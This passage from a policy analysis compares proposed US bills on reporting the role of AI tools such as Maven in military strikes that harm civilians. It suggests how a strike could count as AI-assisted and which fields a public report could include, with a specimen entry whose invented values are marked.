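The separate bills had made less progress. The Senate's defence bill appears to borrow from most or all of the senators' proposals, but there is no sign that either chamber voted on Schiff's, Kelly's or Gillibrand's bill as a whole. Beyer's bill is a draft from mid-July. Ansari submitted her amendment in June. It is unclear whether the House adopted it, and Just Security does not list it among the House bill's AI provisions.

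FastDemocracy's page on H.R. 10189, *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to the House Armed Services Committee on 31 August and lists no later action. It is almost certainly the bill that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced that day in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). The House had already passed the same provision in its defence bill, so the stand-alone version may be a backup in case negotiators drop the provision.

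### Which deaths the proposals would cover

Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring a report on civilian harm. Every six months, the Secretary of Defense would have to give six committees a detailed account of critical incidents in "significant operational use" of AI. The bill gives civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects as examples, followed by "other unintended effects inconsistent with the Law of Armed Conflict". Because of the word "other", a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the whole list covers only unintended effects that broke the law of war. Files obtained by The New York Times show that the Pentagon almost never finds that its own strikes broke that law, so on this reading the accounts could be nearly empty.

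The bill also requires reports about some systems without requiring the records that would explain a strike. The Pentagon would have to report on any AI it uses, including Maven, but would have to record target selection data, the software's logic and the operators' actions only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Maven does not release weapons itself, so the Pentagon could argue that it is not a weapon system. The bill also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets.

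Kelly's bill has the opposite strengths. It would require records on any "artificial intelligence capability", but only as far as practicable. Its repository would include cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked that target. These near misses are probably much more common than deaths, and a military could learn from them before anyone dies. But if software correctly identified an enemy truck and the bomb killed a family beside it, nothing in Kelly's list would clearly require a report.

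The strike on the school in Minab would be a borderline case under Kelly's bill. Nobody appears to have intended to bomb a school, so the target was arguably contrary to the commander's intent. But the commander approved that location, and Maven reportedly repeated what the target database contained. An official who wanted to leave the strike out of the repository could say the software did what the commander asked.

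Under Gillibrand's bill, a contractor that discovered the theft of an AI model would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell Congress. A strike on a school would not trigger a notice unless it involved worrying model behaviour or the Secretary thought Congress needed to know quickly. The bill's record-keeping requirements are much stronger. It would require logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" before officials approve a high-consequence use of AI, a category that explicitly includes target recommendation and intelligence fusion. But this requirement applies before deployment, so it may not cover software the military already uses.

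Ansari's amendment would require the Pentagon to describe how it used AI in the strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June 2026, how accurate the tools were, and what followed from any technical errors. It doesn't mention civilians. The Minab strike falls within those dates, but the Pentagon could say that Maven made no technical error there.

For five years, Beyer's bill would require a commander to verify each target with a second source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This could catch a false detection, but at Minab, the outdated record that people had created might have satisfied the requirement. The report to Congress would describe the new procedures and how often they had delayed or prevented uses of force, but not whether they had protected anyone.

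According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the House's incident programme would cover risks from how people and software work together, which could include staff trusting Maven too much. Much would depend on how the Pentagon implemented the programme. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft provided for protected disclosures but left other details vague. Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an AI-specific assessment of civilian harm, or deals with reviews after a strike to which AI contributed.

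Section 1057 already provides for a public entry on each operation that harmed civilians, but none of the separate bills builds on it. Congress could revive or confirm that section and have each entry also state whether the person who approved the strike was shown an AI system's output, and what that output was for.

### International commitments

No international agreement appears to commit governments to reporting publicly on AI's part in civilian harm. In November 2022, more than 80 countries endorsed a political declaration in Dublin on explosive weapons in populated areas. They agreed, where feasible and appropriate, to collect, share and publish data on how their use of these weapons affects civilians. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands endorsed it, and Israel did not. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't deal with AI, but a government that took it seriously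 would publish most of the basic facts about a harmful strike.

The United States also led a 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to ensure that their own defence personnel can audit their systems' data sources, design and documentation, but it does not commit them to publish the results. A country could therefore meet the terms of both declarations and publish a civilian toll without disclosing AI's part in it.

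### When a strike counts as AI-assisted

The US road-safety regulator has had to define when a crash involves automation. Under a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in June 2021, companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company does not have to establish whether the system caused the crash, and it cannot omit a crash because the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The rule deliberately overcounts, and may include a crash in which another driver runs into the back of an automated car at a red light.

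Counting only AI use within a set time before a strike would work badly for targeting. If the military counted only the 30 seconds before a bomb's release, it would miss almost all planning. If it counted the previous 30 days, it would still miss a building that software had identified two years earlier and that had stayed on a target list since. The 30-day limit would also include a target that analysts had chosen by hand and for which Maven had only found an available aircraft.

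A better rule would count a strike as AI-assisted if an AI system's output was in the target file, or on the screen of someone who approved the attack, at the time of approval. As with the crash rule, nobody would have to prove that the output changed the decision.

This rule works fairly well for known cases. Minab would probably count, even though people made the original error. The vehicle at Barisha would count if the detection was on the screen of someone who approved the attack, even if nobody had prepared a file on it. In the al-Rawi case, Central Command would have had to search the file and report the result, instead of saying it had found "no indication" of AI.

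But the rule would miss some of AI's influence. An analyst might read an AI summary of intercepted calls, decide to look at a particular house because of it, and then write the nomination by hand. The file would not include the summary. Automatic labels on AI products would not solve this, because software cannot track what people remember from them.

Where AI is in general use, a plain "yes" would tell readers very little, so each entry would need to give the function as well:

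- finding or identifying the target
- ranking or recommending it
- choosing the weapon, aircraft or aim point
- estimating civilian harm
- summarising intelligence or drafting documents

A public report could count strikes separately according to how AI was used. Suppose that AI contributed to 2,000 strikes, of which 24 (1.2 per cent) harmed civilians. In 400 of the strikes, software found the target, and eight of these (2 per cent) harmed civilians. In the other 1,600, software only matched an aircraft to a target that analysts had already listed, and 16 (1 per cent) harmed civilians. A single category would hide that the first use of AI had twice the rate of harm. The difference could be due to chance or to the kinds of target involved, but investigators would know which strikes to examine first.

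The road-safety regulator publishes individual crash reports but lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version and the written account of the crash. It also warns against using the data to compare companies, because it does not collect the number of miles each company's vehicles have driven. A list of harmful AI-assisted strikes would have the same weakness unless the report also gave the total number of AI-assisted strikes.

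### The possible fields

The military already records some of the facts a public report could include, and governments have released others or let them become public. For several fields, it is unclear whether a usable record exists.

| Field | Does a record exist? | Has anything similar come out? | Main objection | Workable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and toll | Yes | Yes, in the Pentagon's annual reports | A precise location may reveal a secret site or an ally's role | Per incident, with an approximate place if necessary |
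| State of the assessment | Yes | Africa Command posted it every quarter in 2024 | Publicity may disturb an inquiry | Per incident, including open cases |
| AI output in the target file, and its function | Partly | A court filing on Grok and a book on Maven | It may reveal methods | Per incident, in fixed categories, after a delay |
| Age of the intelligence | Probably, since images and database entries have dates | Files that The New York Times obtained | It may show where surveillance is thin | Per incident, in broad bands, after a delay |
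| Human review time | Unclear | Officers' accounts of Lavender | It is easy to misread or manipulate | Cleared auditors only |
| System version | Probably | Product names, but not versions | An enemy could match it to a known weakness | Product name public, version for cleared auditors |
| Cause of error | Assessors are supposed to record it | Yes, for a few cases | Early findings may be wrong | Per incident, with later corrections |
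| Correction made | Assessors are supposed to record it | Yes, a fence at a weapons range in Syria | It may reveal a weakness that remains | Per incident, once complete |
| Total AI-assisted strikes | Unclear | About 2,000 targets in four days of the Iran war | Small totals may expose individual operations | Aggregated by campaign and function, beside the total for all strikes |

The Department of War's report on 2024 describes an accident at a weapons range in Syria. Because the site was classified, the report places it only in the general vicinity of Al-Hasakah, but it still gives the toll and the recommended fix. If the Pentagon can describe an accident at a secret base this way, secrecy alone is a poor reason to omit the cause from an entry on an air strike.

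The field for AI output would need more options than "yes" and "no". An assessor might find AI output, search the records and find none, discover that the records no longer exist, or not look at all. If the form had only two boxes, assessors would probably mark the last three as "no". The Pentagon could then truthfully report that many strikes had no known AI contribution, when none was known only because nobody had checked.

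Review time is the least suitable field for publication. If a commander knew that Congress would see an average of 20 seconds per target, officers could leave files open while they did something else, which would raise the average without making the reviews more careful. Auditors with security clearances could compare the review time with the sources the officer opened and then interview the officer. The Pentagon's Inspector General or the Government Accountability Office could do this and publish a summary.

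For other fields, the existing timetable offers some protection. If Congress kept the 1 May deadline for reporting on the previous year's operations, the report would appear between four and 16 months after each strike. Giving the age of intelligence in bands could reduce the remaining risk. An entry could state whether the newest intelligence identifying the target was less than a day, a week, a month or a year old, or older. An entry in the oldest band would have pointed to the problem at Minab without revealing which satellite or informant supplied the information.

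### A fuller entry for one death

The table below compares the Department of War's published entry on the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi with an example of a fuller entry. Asterisks mark all invented values, which illustrate the format and are not claims about what happened.

| Item | Published entry | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | Night of 2–3 February 2024, Al Qaim, Iraq | The same |
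| Harm | One man killed, nobody injured | The same |
| Operation and authority | Air strike on a declared hostile force | The same |
| Evidence | Intelligence reports, imagery, open sources and the Iraqi foreign ministry | The same |
| Interviews and site visits | None by the unit involved | The same |
| State of the assessment | Harm accepted | Harm accepted; assessment closed on 1 October 2024* |
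| Object attacked | Not given | Parked car |
| Did AI output reach the approver? | Not given | Yes* |
| Function | Not given | Detected the car in drone video* |
| Who first proposed the target | Not given | An analyst, before the detection* |
| Age of the newest identifying intelligence | Not given | One to seven days* |
| System | Not given | Maven; version available to cleared auditors* |
| Cause of the harm | Not given | The crew did not see a person near the car* |
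| Correction | Not given | A second check for bystanders before release* |
| Response to the family | Condolences; payment under consideration | Condolences; payment made* |

In the specimen, AI contributed to the targeting but had little to do with the death. An analyst had already proposed the target, the software correctly detected a car, and the crew missed a person nearby. A reader who saw only "AI-assisted: yes" might blame the software. If the report also gave the software's function, the order of events and the cause of the death, the reader could see that a better vehicle detector would probably not have prevented it.

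If Central Command's answer to Airwars was correct, the AI field in the real entry should read "none found" and list the records investigators searched. Even this short answer would let outsiders tell whether investigators had checked Maven's logs or only the paperwork.

The added rows contain no images, coordinates, confidence scores or informants' names. The most sensitive row is probably the age of the intelligence. In a particular case, the military could omit that row, give the reason, and still publish the rest.

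### Adaptation, gaming, blame and workload

An enemy could use published entries to adapt. If reports repeatedly linked AI to strikes on vehicles but not on people on foot, fighters might stop driving. But they already have good reason to avoid vehicles, and American officials have publicly demonstrated Maven's vehicle detection. The danger is greater in a small campaign, where one entry could reveal how US forces had followed a particular group. The Pentagon could combine the entries for small campaigns, or for several years of one campaign, until they covered perhaps 50 strikes. Section 1057 would still require it to publish deaths individually.

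Commands might also change their paperwork to make their numbers look better. A planner could retype a software recommendation so that it looked like human work, or an office could rename an AI tool "analytics". Congress could reduce disputes over what counts as AI by having the Pentagon keep a list of covered products, including Maven and any language models inside it. Auditors could then check a random sample of the strikes that a command had reported as free of AI. If 5 per cent of a large number of reports were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong report. These audits work only if the software creates its log automatically and planners cannot edit it.

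Targeting officers might also keep quiet about near misses if they expected them to appear in the press. Kelly's bill would model the repository on aviation safety reporting, in which people disclose mistakes partly because the system protects them. The military could keep voluntary reports confidential and base the public entries on logs and completed assessments. Staff would then have less reason to hide their mistakes, and the public record would not depend on their willingness to disclose them.

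Another objection is that commanders will blame the software. "AI error" may sound like an accident for which nobody is responsible, and a supplier can reply that the military gave it bad data, as Palantir did over Minab. Schiff's bill would address this by holding a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. A public report could help by allowing several causes for each incident, so that officials would not have to choose between blaming the software and blaming people. If the press accounts are right, an entry for Minab might record that the target database was outdated, officials ignored warnings, the software recommended the site, and staff did not check it adequately.

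The workload could be a serious problem in a fast war. If staff spent five minutes on a form for each of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, they would need about 167 hours, or nearly 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for at least five people. Central Command had only one person left on its civilian harm team. It is unrealistic to expect planners to fill in such forms by hand during a campaign, and hurried entries would be unreliable.

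The software could record the product, function and time automatically, and the totals could be calculated from those records. People would have to write about causes only for strikes that harmed civilians. The Department of War put the cost of preparing its entire report on 2024 at about $2,450. That figure presumably leaves out the assessments behind the report, which are much more expensive. But the military is already supposed to carry those out, so most of the new cost would come from building and protecting the logs.
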